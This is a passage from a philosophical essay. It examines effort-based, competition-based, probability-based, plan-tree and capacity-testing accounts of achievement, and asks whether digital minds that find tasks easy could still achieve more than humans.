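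Bradford calls her position the Absolute View, but her readers disagree about what it says. According to *Agents and Achievement*, she holds that the intense effort an activity requires, counted in eff-minutes, "is the same regardless of the agent". Taken literally, this means a theorem demands as much effort from the skilled mind as from the human, so the objection from ease would not arise. But von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, reads her as making difficulty entirely relative to the agent, and her example of one-armed Jim and his shoelaces supports this reading. The most charitable reading is a version of the absolute measure on which some agents need more eff-minutes than others for the same task, but an eff-minute counts the same whoever exerts it.

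Bradford's version is unstable when reserves differ as much as they do in the table. For humans, it makes little difference whether the threshold of intensity is absolute or relative to ability. But an intensity that is hard work for a human might be undemanding for the large mind. If it still counts as intense effort for that mind, the threshold no longer excludes undemanding work. If it doesn't, intensity has to be relative to what the agent can do, and Bradford's account then includes part of the percentage measure.

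### Reasons to prefer the percentage measure

Von Kriegstein also appeals to admiration, finding it very intuitive that there is something admirable about a person who operates near the limits of her abilities. This is intuitive, but admiration is an uncertain guide. Sorensen (2008), in *Effort Expended, Effort Required, and the Theory of the Good*, observes that people who act well with great effort seem to have high moral worth, and so do people who act well effortlessly. The first reaction may favour the percentage measure, but the second doesn't favour any measure of effort.

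Some philosophers argue that wages should reward effort, because people control how hard they try but not how talented they are. This makes sense only if "effort" means percentage effort, since people have no more control over the size of their reserves than over their talent. Von Kriegstein uses the debate to show that percentage effort is a familiar notion, and leaves aside whether the view about wages is correct. The argument should not be extended to welfare, because people can benefit from things they can claim no credit for. A naturally cheerful person, for example, enjoys her life more than a gloomy person does.

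On Bradford's view, talent gives nobody an advantage, but a greater capacity for effort does. Von Kriegstein raises a harder question for her in *On Being Difficult*: if that capacity is an ability like any other, why should it alone give an advantage?

The question is more pressing for digital minds because engineers might be able to add skill and reserves separately. On the absolute measure, adding skill makes the theorem less of an achievement for the mind, while adding reserves makes greater achievements possible, even though the mind has done nothing to earn either.

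Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, answers that we exercise our will extensively when we do something difficult. If exercising the will is good in itself, a mind with more will could have more of this good, just as a mind with greater powers of reasoning could have more of the good of reason. That would explain why the capacity for effort is special. But exercising the will "extensively" could mean using a lot of it or using most of what one has. According to perfectionism, the will should be exercised excellently, and it is unclear which of the two that involves.

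Von Kriegstein thinks that absolute effort matters too. He suggests that a success is more of an achievement the more the agent's actions raised the chance of it. This would explain why winning the lottery is no great achievement, since the chance is tiny whatever one does. It would also explain why making sure that Vermont votes against the Republican candidate for president is no great achievement, since that result is very likely anyway. Someone who spends more resources on a task is generally more likely to succeed than an equally skilled person who spends less, and for this purpose it doesn't matter how much either of them has left over.

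So the contrast in the table is less stark than it first looks. If the large mind spends 60,000 units on a problem that nobody could solve with 1,000, its effort has raised the chance of success considerably, and von Kriegstein can count this in its favour even though its percentage effort is no higher than the human's. But skill also raises the chance of success. A brilliant mind that solves the same problem easily may have made just as much difference to that chance. Once raising the chance of success counts towards the size of an achievement, the objection from ease no longer shows that an effortless success is worth almost nothing.

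### How long a mind has

To calculate percentage effort, one has to decide how far into the future to look for available resources. Von Kriegstein rejects counting only the most intense moment, because a person who works for one hour at 60% of her maximum would then make more effort than a person who works for ten hours at 50%. He also rejects averaging over the hours of work, because duration then doesn't matter. An hour at 50% and an hour at 90% average 70%, but so do two hours of each. Finally, he rejects a window that closes when the agent reaches her goal, because someone who took a day off halfway through would score lower than someone who did identical work without the break.

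He therefore keeps the window open until the last moment when the agent could still reach the goal. Sometimes the goal itself includes a deadline, such as finishing college within four years. Sometimes events impose one, since a person can only win recognition from her role model while the role model is alive. If nothing else sets a limit, the window closes when the agent dies. For an agent whose maximum intensity stays constant, the formula then becomes:

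percentage effort = (average intensity ÷ maximum intensity) × (time worked ÷ length of the window)

Percentage effort is low for open-ended goals, even for humans. Imagine a woman who decides at thirty to write a history of her town, works on it for 8,000 hours at full intensity, and dies at eighty. She had about 292,000 waking hours available for it, so her percentage effort is under 3%. A digital mind that worked just as long and hard, but had a hundred times as many hours available, would have a hundredth of her percentage. The longer its life, the closer that percentage gets to zero. A mind with no natural death might still end eventually, because hardware fails and owners switch things off, but nobody could calculate its percentage effort until it did.

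Deadlines don't entirely solve the problem, because a fast mind can do so much before they arrive. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain and has one day to solve a problem has a thousand subjective days, or nearly three years. If it solves the problem after struggling without a break for a subjective week, it has used 0.7% of its available time. A human who struggled in the same way for a week, with a one-week deadline, would have used 100%.

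Very short lives produce the reverse result. Operators might start up a copy of a mind for a single task and delete it afterwards. If the copy works at full intensity throughout, its percentage effort is 100%, even if the task was to alphabetize a list of names. Suppose two copies find the same proof in the same way, each working at full intensity for ten subjective minutes. The operators delete one immediately and leave the other running for ten subjective years. If either could have gone on looking for the proof for as long as it existed, the deleted copy scores 100% and the survivor about 0.0002%. If the operators had planned to delete both and then changed their minds about one, their decision would have shrunk an achievement that was already complete.

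Von Kriegstein anticipates the human version of this worry, that dying young raises a person's percentage effort without any extra work, and he accepts the result. He thinks someone who achieves an open-ended goal and dies at thirty has in one sense achieved more than someone who achieves the same goal and lives for decades longer, because the first person has put more of herself into it. He could say the same about the deleted copy. This reply has some merit, since a project that filled a whole life does have a special place in that life. But the objection from ease is about how difficult the proof was, and deleting a mind sooner doesn't make its work any harder.

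These cases are a good reason to give up the time window, but they don't refute the idea of measuring effort by shares. One could multiply the share of its maximum intensity at which a mind works by the hours it works, which gives a total in full-effort hours. Von Kriegstein doesn't propose this, but it gives the right answers in the cases that led him to his window. Ten hours at 50% come to five full-effort hours, and one hour at 60% comes to 0.6. Doubling the hours doubles the total, and a day off makes no difference. The two copies that found the same proof come out equal, because how long they had left to live doesn't affect the total. The proposal gives up his verdict that a person who sets herself an earlier deadline achieves slightly more by doing the same work, but that verdict was not very compelling.

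With this change, though, the measure no longer has an upper limit. Large reserves still give a mind no advantage in themselves, but working for longer does. A mind that struggled with one problem for a thousand subjective years would build up far more hours of full effort than any human could in a lifetime. So even someone who measures effort as a share of a mind's reserves could accept that a digital mind might benefit more from a single achievement than any human could.

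### Wasted effort

All these measures count what an agent puts in, and agents often put in more than they need to. In another of von Kriegstein's examples, Ahmed and Boris reach similar goals, but Ahmed makes much more effort. He may have tried things at random when a few minutes' thought would have shown him the best way, pushed harder than necessary, or persisted with a strategy after deciding it wouldn't work. Von Kriegstein doesn't think unnecessary effort makes an achievement greater. He adds that people who do more than a goal requires have often adopted a further goal, such as finishing early or doing the job especially well, in which case they do achieve more.

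We could count as wasted any effort beyond the least this particular agent needed to succeed without relying more on luck. But it is hard to decide which facts about the agent to hold fixed. If Ahmed always proceeds by trial and error, it is not clear that he could have saved effort by planning. If we hold everything about him fixed, he could only have done what he did, and none of his effort was wasted.

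On von Kriegstein's test, all the effort an agent puts into pursuing a goal counts, except effort that she believes makes no positive difference to her chances of success. Ahmed's trial and error counts, because his failed attempts were obstacles that he had to overcome. His work on the strategy he had already given up on doesn't count. When he pushes harder than necessary, the extra effort counts only if he doesn't realise that it is unnecessary. The agent's belief is about her chances of success, and the test uses it to decide whether her effort adds to her achievement. These are different questions, so the test isn't circular, though it may seem to say that effort is wasted if the agent thinks it is wasted.

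This means a capable mind can't answer the objection from ease by adding irrelevant effort. The skilled mind proves the theorem with 6 units of effort, and it could put another 594 into irrelevant calculations to match the human's 600. But the extra effort wouldn't count, because the mind would know that the calculations were irrelevant.

The test works less well for checking. Suppose the large mind uses 600 units to find its proof and then 59,400 more to check it repeatedly. Each check makes it very slightly more likely that the proof is correct, and the mind knows this, so the test counts all 60,000 units. It is hard to believe that the thousandth check adds as much to the achievement as the work of finding the proof. A stricter test could weight effort by how much the agent expects it to improve her chances of success.

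Relying on the agent's beliefs also rewards some kinds of ignorance. This seems acceptable for a human beginner, who has a harder time because she doesn't know the shortcuts. But engineers could give the skilled mind a false belief that the 594 units of irrelevant calculation were helping. By the absolute measure, it would then be credited with 100 times as much effort as an otherwise identical mind that ran the same calculations but knew they didn't help. It seems strange that the deluded mind would be so much better off.

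The test also fails to deal with the extrinsic difficulties that Hassan describes. A weightlifter with numb fingers needs the extra effort and knows it, so all of it counts, as does the extra effort of a mind whose designers have damaged its memory. To exclude such effort, one would have to determine which difficulties belong to the task itself, which can't be done from the agent's beliefs about her chances.

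## Difficulty measured by what a task costs others

On Dunkle's competition account, a task is difficult if other people would have to work hard to match what the agent did, however easy or hard the agent found it. The weightlifter's numb fingers are a problem only for accounts that count the agent's own effort. On Dunkle's account, they don't make the lift any more difficult, because most weightlifters have feeling in their fingers. If Dunkle's account is right, difficulty doesn't depend on the agent's own ability, and the second premise of the objection from ease is false.

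### The competition account

Dunkle accepts the Difficulty View and explains difficulty in four clauses:

1. Difficulty is a matter of degrees of effort.
2. How difficult an activity is for someone depends on how much effort it would take an average member of a reference class, the group that sets the standard.
3. The reference class contains the agents who are doing, or have done, activities of the same kind.
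4. To count as difficult, an activity must take the class sufficiently more effort than an average activity of that kind does.

The account therefore compares two averages, and we can call the gap between them the surplus:

surplus = average effort for this task − average effort for a typical task of its kind

The larger the surplus, the greater the achievement. Dunkle doesn't specify how large it has to be before a task counts as difficult. People also don't have to be literally competing. A philosopher who writes a groundbreaking book in a new field has no rivals, but an average philosopher might still have struggled to write it.

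On this account, a violinist who performs a technical piece with ease still achieves something valuable, because an average professional would find it much harder than most other pieces. This contradicts Bradford's verdict on the virtuoso. If we compare the violinist only with other virtuosi, a piece that would challenge most of them counts, but a routine one might not. Dunkle is inclined to think that the violinist's performance may involve several achievements, one for each comparison.

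One might reply that her real achievement was acquiring the skill. Dunkle answers with two painters, Helga and Liam, who have followed the same patient routine and had identical careers for years. This year Helga paints, with unusual ease, a picture that starts a new movement. Liam works just as methodically but produces nothing comparable. Helga has surely achieved more than Liam, although both have become the same sort of artist. If so, a copied digital mind that has never practised anything can achieve as much by proving a theorem as a mind that has.

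### Lucky finds

Because the agent's own effort doesn't count, neither does the way the agent succeeded. Dunkle discusses a treasure-hunter who follows a dowsing rod through a desert and stumbles on buried treasure. The trek was exhausting, but it adds nothing to the achievement, since an average treasure-hunter wouldn't use a dowsing rod. The achievement's value depends on how much effort an average treasure-hunter would need to find this treasure, compared with an average treasure. If it was unusually well hidden, finding it is a valuable achievement, even by luck.

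Dunkle offers two cases to persuade the many people who will resist this. Jack, an ordinary baseball player, faces a pitcher who is pitching the best game of his life. Jack misjudges where the ball is going and swings lower than he means to, but the two mistakes cancel out and he hits a home run. Jesuina searches expertly for a wreck in a stretch of the Pacific too large for anyone to cover in a lifetime, and she finds it. Both were lucky, and both seem to have achieved something great. If we discounted Jesuina's achievement because she was lucky, finding the wreck in the ocean would count for no more than finding it by the same methods in a small bay.

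Lotteries are a harder case for the account. An average player would need enormous effort to buy enough tickets to be likely to win, so on this account winning with a single ticket seems extremely difficult. Dunkle could answer that an average player who won would also have done it with one ticket, and so with little effort. But by the same reasoning, an average treasure-hunter who stumbled on the treasure would have needed little effort, so the dowser's find would not be an achievement either.

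In *Succeeding Competently*, von Kriegstein (2019) sets a stricter condition, that a success is an achievement only if the agent's actions made it likely and she took them for that reason. This excludes the lottery winner and the dowser. Taken strictly, it also excludes Jesuina, who was more likely to fail than to succeed, and that seems too harsh.

The condition does better with a case that could arise only for digital minds. Suppose operators run a million copies of a mind, each copy guesses a different proof, and one guess is right. An average mathematician would have needed great effort to find that proof. So on the competition account the lucky copy has a great achievement and the other 999,999 have none, although they all did the same thing. Von Kriegstein can deny that the lucky copy achieved anything, since its guess had only a one in a million chance of being right.

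### Competing with oneself

The reference class can shrink to a single person. Dunkle imagines that Usain Bolt keeps breaking his own world record in the 100 metres until all other athletes give up the event. Comparisons with their runs would matter less and less, and eventually the difficulty of his latest run would depend only on how much effort his earlier self would have needed to match it. People value personal bests in roughly this way. A jogger who beats her usual time has achieved something, while one who is unusually out of breath at her usual speed probably hasn't.

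A digital mind without peers could therefore still achieve things by outdoing its earlier self. But it might improve without doing anything. If engineers doubled its abilities overnight, its ordinary work the next day would have taken its earlier self far more effort than usual, and so would count as achievement. Dunkle accepts lucky achievements, so he could accept these as well, but they seem to belong to the engineers.

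### One theorem, three reference classes

Dunkle doesn't discuss digital minds, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a certain theorem would take an average human mathematician 900 units of effort to prove, while a typical proof takes 300. A digital mind proves the theorem with 3 units. If human mathematicians are the reference class, the surplus is 600, the same as for a human who proved the theorem. The mind's own effort doesn't affect the surplus, so it wouldn't matter whether anything that happens in a computer amounts to effort.

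Now suppose that there are many digital minds, and that each of them would need 3 units for this theorem, as for any other. If they are the reference class, the surplus is nil. A class that combines 1,000 humans with 999,000 digital minds has these averages:

(1,000 × 900 + 999,000 × 3) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 3.9 units for this theorem

(1,000 × 300 + 999,000 × 3) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 3.3 units for a typical theorem

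| Reference class | This theorem | Typical theorem | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 900 | 300 | 600 |
| Digital minds only | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 3.9 | 3.3 | 0.6 |

The surplus doesn't depend on who proves the theorem, since the account ignores the prover's own effort. In the combined class, a human who struggled with the proof for years gets the same 0.6 as the digital mind. That is probably too little for the theorem to count as difficult. If "an average member" means a typical member, not a statistical mean, the human gets nothing, because the typical member of this class is a digital mind.

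The surplus would still be 0.6 if digital minds needed 300 units for every theorem instead of 3, because each human contributes a surplus of 600 to the average, each digital mind contributes nothing, and only one member in a thousand is human. So the human's proof loses its value because digital minds find this theorem no harder than any other. If it took them 90 units where a typical theorem takes 3, the surplus for the combined class would be about 87.5, and proving it would be a substantial achievement for anyone.

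### Who belongs in the class

Taken literally, the third clause puts humans and digital minds in the same group, because both do mathematics. But the other sprinters have also run the 100 metres, and Dunkle still excludes them from the comparison once Bolt is far ahead of them. Human mathematicians could be excluded for the same reason when a digital mind vastly outperforms them. The mind's competitors would then be other digital minds, and its surplus would be zero.

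This would bring back the objection from ease. If we choose a reference class by how able its members are, an average member will need about as much effort as the agent does. Difficulty then depends on the agent's own abilities again, which the competition account was supposed to avoid. Comparing virtuosi with other virtuosi has the same drawback. A defender of the account should therefore sort agents by what they do rather than by how good they are at it.

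Dunkle's answer to another objection bears on where to draw the line. The jazz guitarist Django Reinhardt lost the use of two fingers on his fretting hand and later became one of the great players. According to the objection, his music was more of an achievement than the same music would have been from a guitarist who could use all four fingers. Dunkle replies that there are two achievements here. The first was becoming a virtuoso again, which was probably harder for Reinhardt. But he had to develop different techniques with few models to follow, so this was a different activity with its own reference class. The second was the performances themselves, which were fluent and showed no strain. They belong with those of other guitarists, and Dunkle thinks it would be condescending to put them in a separate class because of his injury.

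By the same reasoning, it would be condescending to call a theorem a great achievement "for a human". The human's proof would have to go into the combined class, where it is worth very little. Learning mathematics is different because a human spends years on it, while a digital mind may start out with the skill, so the two hardly engage in the same activity. So even if digital minds made a human's proofs less valuable, she could keep the full value of having learned to find them.

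This reply works for Reinhardt because his struggle was over by the time he performed. It works less well for Keller's one-legged runner, who struggles during the marathon itself. Dunkle must either say that her marathon is no more of an achievement than anyone else's or treat it as a distinct activity. If it is distinct, human mathematicians, who get tired, forget things and work slowly, could claim the same about their mathematics. He says that the answer depends on whether a struggle makes an activity distinct, but he leaves a full account of how to tell activities apart for later work.

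### Counting copies

The combined class contains a million agents, but the 999,000 digital minds might all be copies of one program. The surplus is 0.6 if we count each copy, but 599.4 if we count all the copies as one member, which reduces the class to 1,001. So almost all the value of the human's proof depends on whether we count the copies separately.

There is a good case for counting each copy separately, since identical twins are two people and digital copies could soon lead different lives with different interests. Dunkle compares the agent with actual persons, living or historical, so copies that nobody has run wouldn't count. But once operators ran them, each would be an agent engaged in mathematics.

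The case against giving identical copies full weight is that we learn nothing new about how hard the theorem is from a second copy. If a thousand identical thermometers gave one reading and a thermometer of a different make gave another, we wouldn't determine the temperature by averaging them all. But this argument works only if the class is a way of finding out how difficult a task is. For Dunkle, a task's difficulty is the average effort of the class, so he would need some independent reason to give identical copies less weight.

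Without one, operators could change the value of people's achievements by starting up programs. They could also increase it. Suppose they ran 999,000 weak digital minds, each of which would need 500 units for a typical proof and 10,000 for this one. The surplus would rise to about 9,500, and the human would gain about sixteen times as much from the proof as she would if compared only with human mathematicians. Nobody should believe that running these minds would do her this much good.

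### Whether newcomers could make a human worse off

Digital minds needn't affect what people achieved before such minds existed. The third clause covers agents who are or have been engaged in an activity, so the natural reading fixes the class of agents at the time of the achievement. If later agents were included, each new digital mathematician would make Euclid's life worse.

The problem remains for later achievements. Two human mathematicians in different worlds could live identical lives and prove the same theorem after the same years of work. In one world, operators have started 999,000 digital mathematicians in a data centre that the human mathematician there never hears of. If the combined class sets the standard, she gets one thousandth of the benefit her counterpart gets.

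This is hard to accept, even though welfare can sometimes depend on what others do. For example, being the first to prove the theorem might be good for her, and whether she was first depends on others. *Competitive Value, Noncompetitive Value, and Life's Meaning* rejects Harry Frankfurt's claim that comparative value is just a formal relation between two items, and distinguishes engaging with competitive value from participating in a competition. A human who enters a contest with digital minds and loses has failed to get something she was trying to get, whereas the woman who has never heard of the data centre succeeded in proving the theorem she set out to prove.

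Dunkle could use his suggestion about the violinist and say that the human has two achievements, a great one among humans and a negligible one among all mathematicians. But a theory of welfare has to determine how much she benefits overall. If success relative to any class counts, she keeps her 600, but so does the digital mind, which has also outdone human mathematicians. If only success among one's own kind counts, she gets 600 and the digital mind gets nothing. If only success among all mathematicians counts, each gets 0.6. The four clauses don't settle which of these measures to use, or therefore whether digital minds could be super-achievers.

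The problem remains if we compare products instead of effort. In *The Nature of Achievement*, Choi objects to a view modelled on the competition account. In Choi's example, Andrea finds a scribble book that her son has hidden. An average person would struggle to find it, but Choi denies that finding something so worthless is an achievement. Choi prefers the view that a product can be an achievement if it is valuable in a relevant field, such as art or historical research, and more valuable than most of what others have achieved or could achieve there. A human's theorem could easily fail this test once digital minds could prove thousands of better ones.

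### Difficulty as a low chance of success

Difficulty can also be measured by how likely people are to fail at a task, however easy the achiever finds it. Von Kriegstein observes that Lionel Messi does more difficult things on the football pitch than von Kriegstein does, and that this is part of why Messi achieves more. Messi may not find his matches any harder than an amateur finds his own. Messi's years of training don't explain the difference either, because some mediocre semi-professional has probably trained just as hard.

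Von Kriegstein doesn't measure this sort of difficulty by the effort of others either, because trying harder often doesn't help. Very good violinists try as hard as they can both in Paganini's caprices and in slightly easier pieces, but they are more likely to make a mistake in the caprices. This is a problem for Dunkle too, since a task can be more difficult without anybody putting more effort into it. And if no human could ever prove a certain theorem, the amount of effort it would take an average mathematician is undefined.

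Von Kriegstein therefore proposes, as a first sketch, that an activity is difficult to the extent that an adult human of average capabilities would be likely to fail at it. He counts this difficulty in addition to the achiever's own effort. On his view, a virtuoso's effortless performance is an achievement, but a lesser one than Messi's equally extraordinary play, which also takes enormous effort. Likewise, a theorem that a digital mind proved easily would be an achievement, but a lesser one than if the mind had also found it hard. Dunkle worries that it is unclear how the two kinds of difficulty combine.

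The same idea helps with the suggestion that an achievement is greater the more the agent's actions raised the chance of success. To measure that increase, we need a baseline. Von Kriegstein prefers the chance that a "standardized agent" in the same position would have had if that agent had pursued the same goal, though he leaves open who this agent is. If the baseline were instead the chance of success had the agent done nothing, he points out, crossing the street would be a great achievement, because someone who doesn't try to cross has almost no chance of reaching the other side.

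The choice of standard matters far more for digital minds than for humans, for whom a rough answer may do. Suppose an average human mathematician has a 1% chance of proving a theorem within a year, and an average digital mind has a 98% chance. A gifted human works in a way that gives her a 41% chance, a digital mind works in a way that gives it a 99% chance, and both succeed. If the average human mathematician is the standard, the human raised the chance by 40 percentage points and the digital mind by 98. If the average digital mind is the standard, the digital mind raised it by one point and the human fell 57 points short, which would absurdly imply that she achieved less than nothing.

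A human standard avoids this result. If we keep it fixed, it also protects human achievements from newcomers. But it fails to distinguish between the things that only digital minds can do. An average adult has no chance of proving a moderately deep theorem or a far deeper one. A digital mind sure to prove either would raise the chance from zero to 100% in both cases, even if it proved the first in a moment and the second was the best work of its life. An average over all minds would distinguish the two proofs better, but it would change whenever operators started more copies.

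It is also unclear which of an agent's advantages we should give the standard agent. Von Kriegstein considers a rich kid who buys an expensive car. An average person couldn't afford it, but buying it isn't difficult, because an average person with the same money could do it easily. If we treated talent the same way, playing the caprices wouldn't count as difficult either, because an average person with a virtuoso's skill could play them. He concludes that external endowments such as wealth make a task less difficult, while internal ones such as talent enable the agent to do more difficult things.

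The distinction between wealth and talent is fairly clear for humans, but less clear for a digital mind that rents ten times its usual hardware for an afternoon and proves a theorem. If the hardware is like wealth, we should imagine the standard agent with the same hardware, and the theorem may turn out to be easy. If it is like talent, the mind has done something very difficult. When the extra hardware simply makes the mind think faster, neither description is obviously wrong.

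## Accounts that value complex plans or fully used abilities

Dunkle and von Kriegstein can't say how difficult a theorem is until they have chosen a group or a standard agent for comparison, and digital minds make that choice hard. Two other accounts don't require that choice. The first is from *Games and the Good* (2006), a debate in which Hurka measures an achievement by the structure of the plan behind it and Tasioulas argues against him. Shulman and Bostrom cite the paper as if the two agreed. The second account is Hirji's, on which an achievement must use one of the agent's abilities to nearly its full extent.

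### Hurka's plan tree

Hurka thinks people on Nozick's experience machine lack a good he calls "rational connection to reality". Its theoretical half is knowledge, in which a person's mind matches the world. Its practical half is achievement, in which she makes the world match her mind by reaching a goal she had good reason to believe she would reach.

Some knowledge is worth more than other knowledge. A law that explains many facts is better to know than the number of grains of sand on each of seven beaches. Hurka treats goals in the same way, except that the links between them run from means to end. Each goal that a person reaches without relying on luck is worth one unit, plus one more unit for every other goal she reached as a means to it. His example has one goal at the top, two below it, and two below each of those. Here is the same tree with invented goals:

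```
Prove the theorem (7)
├── Prove the first lemma (3)
│   ├── Find a suitable bound (1)
│   └── Deal with the exceptional cases (1)
└── Prove the second lemma (3)
    ├── Construct an example (1)
    └── Show that it is unique (1)
```

The total is 17 units, while seven unrelated goals would be worth only seven. If bad luck ruins the proof after the mathematician has proved both lemmas, the top goal no longer counts and her total is ten.

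Hurka calls these numbers artificial, and his tree has only three levels. But nothing in his rule stops the tree from growing. If every goal above the bottom level has two sub-goals, a tree with *n* levels contains 2ⁿ − 1 goals and is worth (*n* − 1) × 2ⁿ + 1 units:

| Levels | Goals | Total value | Value per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 17 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 31 | 129 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,217 | 9.0 |
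| 20 | 1,048,575 | 19,922,945 | 19.0 |

To complete the largest of these plans, a person would have to reach about 57 goals a day for fifty years, all for a single end. A digital mind that ran a thousand times faster and kept the same pace in subjective time would finish in less than three weeks. The rule doesn't include the agent's effort or ability, so it has no ceiling at the human level.

The rise in value per goal depends on counting a distant sub-goal as fully as a near one. If a sub-goal's contribution instead fell to a quarter of its size with each further level down, no single goal in these trees could be worth more than two units, however many levels lay beneath it. The total would still grow with the number of goals, so a mind that could carry out larger plans would still gain more.

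Hurka suggests that an achievement might be worth more if its sub-goals are of different kinds, if it hits a precise target, or if its goal extends over a long time or many objects. He also allows that a plan made up only of repetitive sub-goals may have no significant value, and checking a billion simple cases one after another would be such a plan. But a digital mind could also exceed human levels of variety, precision and extent, so these refinements don't set an upper limit on the measure either.

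### Whether the goals have to be challenging

Shulman and Bostrom include the word "challenging" in their summary of this account, but they describe the projects of digital super-achievers only as elaborate. If a goal must be challenging for the mind that pursues it, this description omits the condition that, according to the objection from ease, such minds will fail to meet.

Hurka thinks difficult activities are good as such. But when he explains what makes some achievements greater than others, he mentions complexity, physical challenge, skill and ingenuity, and does not mention effort. He also says a good game must be difficult "by absolute standards". Rock, paper, scissors fails this test. Its rules make winning harder by forbidding players to wait for the opponent's throw, but it is still not challenging.

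On the plan tree account, difficulty is also a by-product of what makes an activity valuable. A more complex plan has more places where something crucial can go wrong, and it takes more skill to keep track of. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and fails if any step fails. A person who gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing it, while a digital mind that gets each step right 99.99% of the time has a 99% chance. The plan is much harder for the person, but if both succeed, they have completed the same tree, and its value doesn't depend on how likely either was to fail.

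So Shulman and Bostrom may drop the word "challenging" if it means hard for the agent. If it means difficult by absolute standards, an elaborate plan with varied sub-goals will normally be challenging anyway.

The requirement of justified belief even favours the mind that finds things easy, which shows how far the account is from rewarding struggle. With a 37% chance of success, the person can hardly be justified in believing that she will complete the plan, so on a strict reading her success is too lucky to count in full. The digital mind is justified in believing that it will complete its plan, so its success is not discounted in this way. This seems unfair to the person, and a defender of the account should probably require something weaker than justified belief.

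However, Hurka also says that tying a shoelace isn't an achievement unless one has some disability, which makes achievement relative to the agent. We can use the tree to explain this without mentioning effort. A man with one arm may have to work out a sequence of steps for something that other people do in one practised movement, so his tree is larger than theirs. By the same reasoning, though, great ability can make a tree smaller. A mind that sees the whole proof at a glance has no lemmas to prove. Hurka says that a goal reached without complex means might have just one unit of value, so this mind would get one unit while the mathematician gets 17.

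On Hurka's account, then, a digital mind that finds the theorem easy keeps the full 17 units if it carries out an elaborate plan without strain, but loses nearly all of them if it needs no plan. Shulman and Bostrom's super-achievers do carry out elaborate plans, but practice tends to turn plans into routines. Voyager, the Minecraft program, can run a saved skill as a single action even though the skill contains many steps. It is unclear whether those steps still count as goals. Hurka says that complex plans require one to monitor one's progress, which suggests that an agent must have a sub-goal in mind for it to count, and a fluent typist doesn't have each letter in mind.

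The rule also has the opposite problem of rewarding detours. By this standard, a mind that could prove a theorem in three lines would achieve more by proving it with a thousand lemmas, as long as it used them all. Danaher's brute-force solutions would likewise count for more than his friend's elegant ones. Hurka could answer that the short proof takes more ingenuity, which he says also makes an achievement greater, but the tree doesn't measure ingenuity.

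### Tasioulas and the man who counts grass

John Tasioulas objects that a goal can be difficult to reach and still not be worth the trouble. Ridge (2021), in *Games and the Good Life*, recounts Tasioulas's example of Joe, whose main pursuit in life is counting the blades of grass on as many lawns as he can in a year. Joe counts by hand for twelve hours a day, fasts every other day, and has to remember all the totals. He becomes ten times as good at this as an amateur. Tasioulas thinks Joe's feat is an achievement by Hurka's standard but has no value, except perhaps in the reasoning Joe does along the way.

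Tasioulas concludes that overcoming difficulty is valuable only within an activity that is worthwhile for some other reason. Ridge reports that Tasioulas calls this other value the "framing value", and that in games it is typically play. If Joe counted grass for fun, in his spare time, for no more than a week each year and without endangering his health, it would be easier to believe that he had achieved something, and easier still if other people joined in.

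Hurka can answer this with his remark about repetitive sub-goals, since counting one blade of grass is much like counting the next. But the objection still applies to more varied plans. A digital mind might set out to arrange all the pebbles on an uninhabited planet in order of weight, with a twenty-level plan that requires it to design spacecraft, mine metals, build robots and predict landslides. By the table above, the finished project would be worth nearly twenty million units. Few people would believe that it does the mind more good than a lifetime of successful medical research would do a human.

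In 2006 Hurka could reply that a good goal adds to the value of achieving it. He thought we should admire Nelson Mandela more than the chess champion Garry Kasparov for this reason. But unless the added value grows with the size of the plan, a large enough arrangement of pebbles will still outweigh the medical research. Hurka also seems less willing to give this reply now. According to Moore's summary of his 2024 Oxford lectures, he holds that achieving a morally neutral goal can be just as valuable as achieving a morally good one. On this view, any further value lies in the agent's motives or in the effects.

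Tasioulas's objection makes some of Shulman and Bostrom's ever more elaborate projects look less valuable, but it doesn't support the objection from ease. A digital mathematician can appeal to a framing value, because mathematical understanding is worth having. And Joe works extremely hard, but if Tasioulas is right, his effort does nothing to make his life better.

### Hirji on testing the limits of an ability

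Hirji agrees with Bradford that the agent must competently cause a product, but she replaces the difficulty condition with a requirement that the process "tests the limit" of one of the agent's perfectionist capacities. Besides the will, she thinks these plausibly include practical and theoretical reason, creativity and physical ability. A professional athlete uses her physical ability when she crosses a room, but only something like a record-breaking marathon tests its limit. A run that nearly breaks the record is still an achievement, and the closer an activity comes to the limit, the more valuable it is.

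Her example of two songwriters shows how this differs from counting effort. Taylor is much more talented than Katy. They work equally hard and each writes the best songs she can, but Taylor's are beautiful and Katy's are mediocre. Bradford holds that their achievements have equal essential value because they took equal effort. Hirji reaches a similar verdict, but her reason is that both women have fully expressed their creative ability.

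She then changes the story so that Taylor has a concussion and, while recovering, can only write songs as mediocre as Katy's. Taylor has headaches and trouble concentrating, so she works even harder than Katy. On Bradford's view, Taylor's achievement is now greater. Hirji says it is greater as an exercise of the will but smaller as a creative achievement, because the songs don't express what Taylor can do as a songwriter.

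Hirji extends the point to a whole life with the case of William and Judith, adapted from Virginia Woolf's *A Room of One's Own*. They are equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William goes to school and then to London, where he writes some of the classics of Western literature. Judith has to do housework and marry against her will, and in her spare moments she writes sonnets of middling quality. If Judith faces more difficulty than William, Bradford's view implies that her achievement has more essential value than his, and more than it would have had if she had led an easier life and written much better poems.

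Bradford can reply that William's achievement is greater in other ways, since his works have delighted people for centuries, and that we tend to overlook how much determination Judith needed to write anything. Hirji grants that Judith has done something impressive. But if the two had struggled equally, William would have struggled with his writing, and Judith mostly with the obstacles that kept her from it. Judith's achievement was largely psychological, and she never had the chance to achieve what she could have as a poet. Saying that she failed to reach her goal would not help, because it would imply that she could have achieved more by aiming lower.

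These cases strengthen the doubt about making a digital mind's work harder by damaging its memory. Like Taylor after her concussion, the mind might exercise its will more, but it would lose the chance to do its best work. If Hirji is right, it would be a mistake to assume that the damage benefits the mind overall.

### When ease is a merit

Hirji also argues that ease can itself be part of an achievement. She imagines a very talented violinist who plays a beginner's tune perfectly and takes no special pride in it. After months of practice, he plays an extremely complex piece just as easily. He would naturally be proud both of making no mistakes and of playing without a struggle. His ease shows how far he has developed his skill. If he had practised less and played just as accurately but with a struggle, he would not have fully expressed his ability as a musician.

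Hirji counts the performance as a further achievement, on top of acquiring the skill. If the performer had injured his wrist just before the concert, he would have achieved less, although his skill would be the same. Hirji compares him with Aristotle's virtuous person, who does the right thing gladly, while a merely self-controlled person has to force herself. The virtuous person exercises her will less but has developed her moral capacities further. A perfectly motivated digital mind would resemble the virtuous person.

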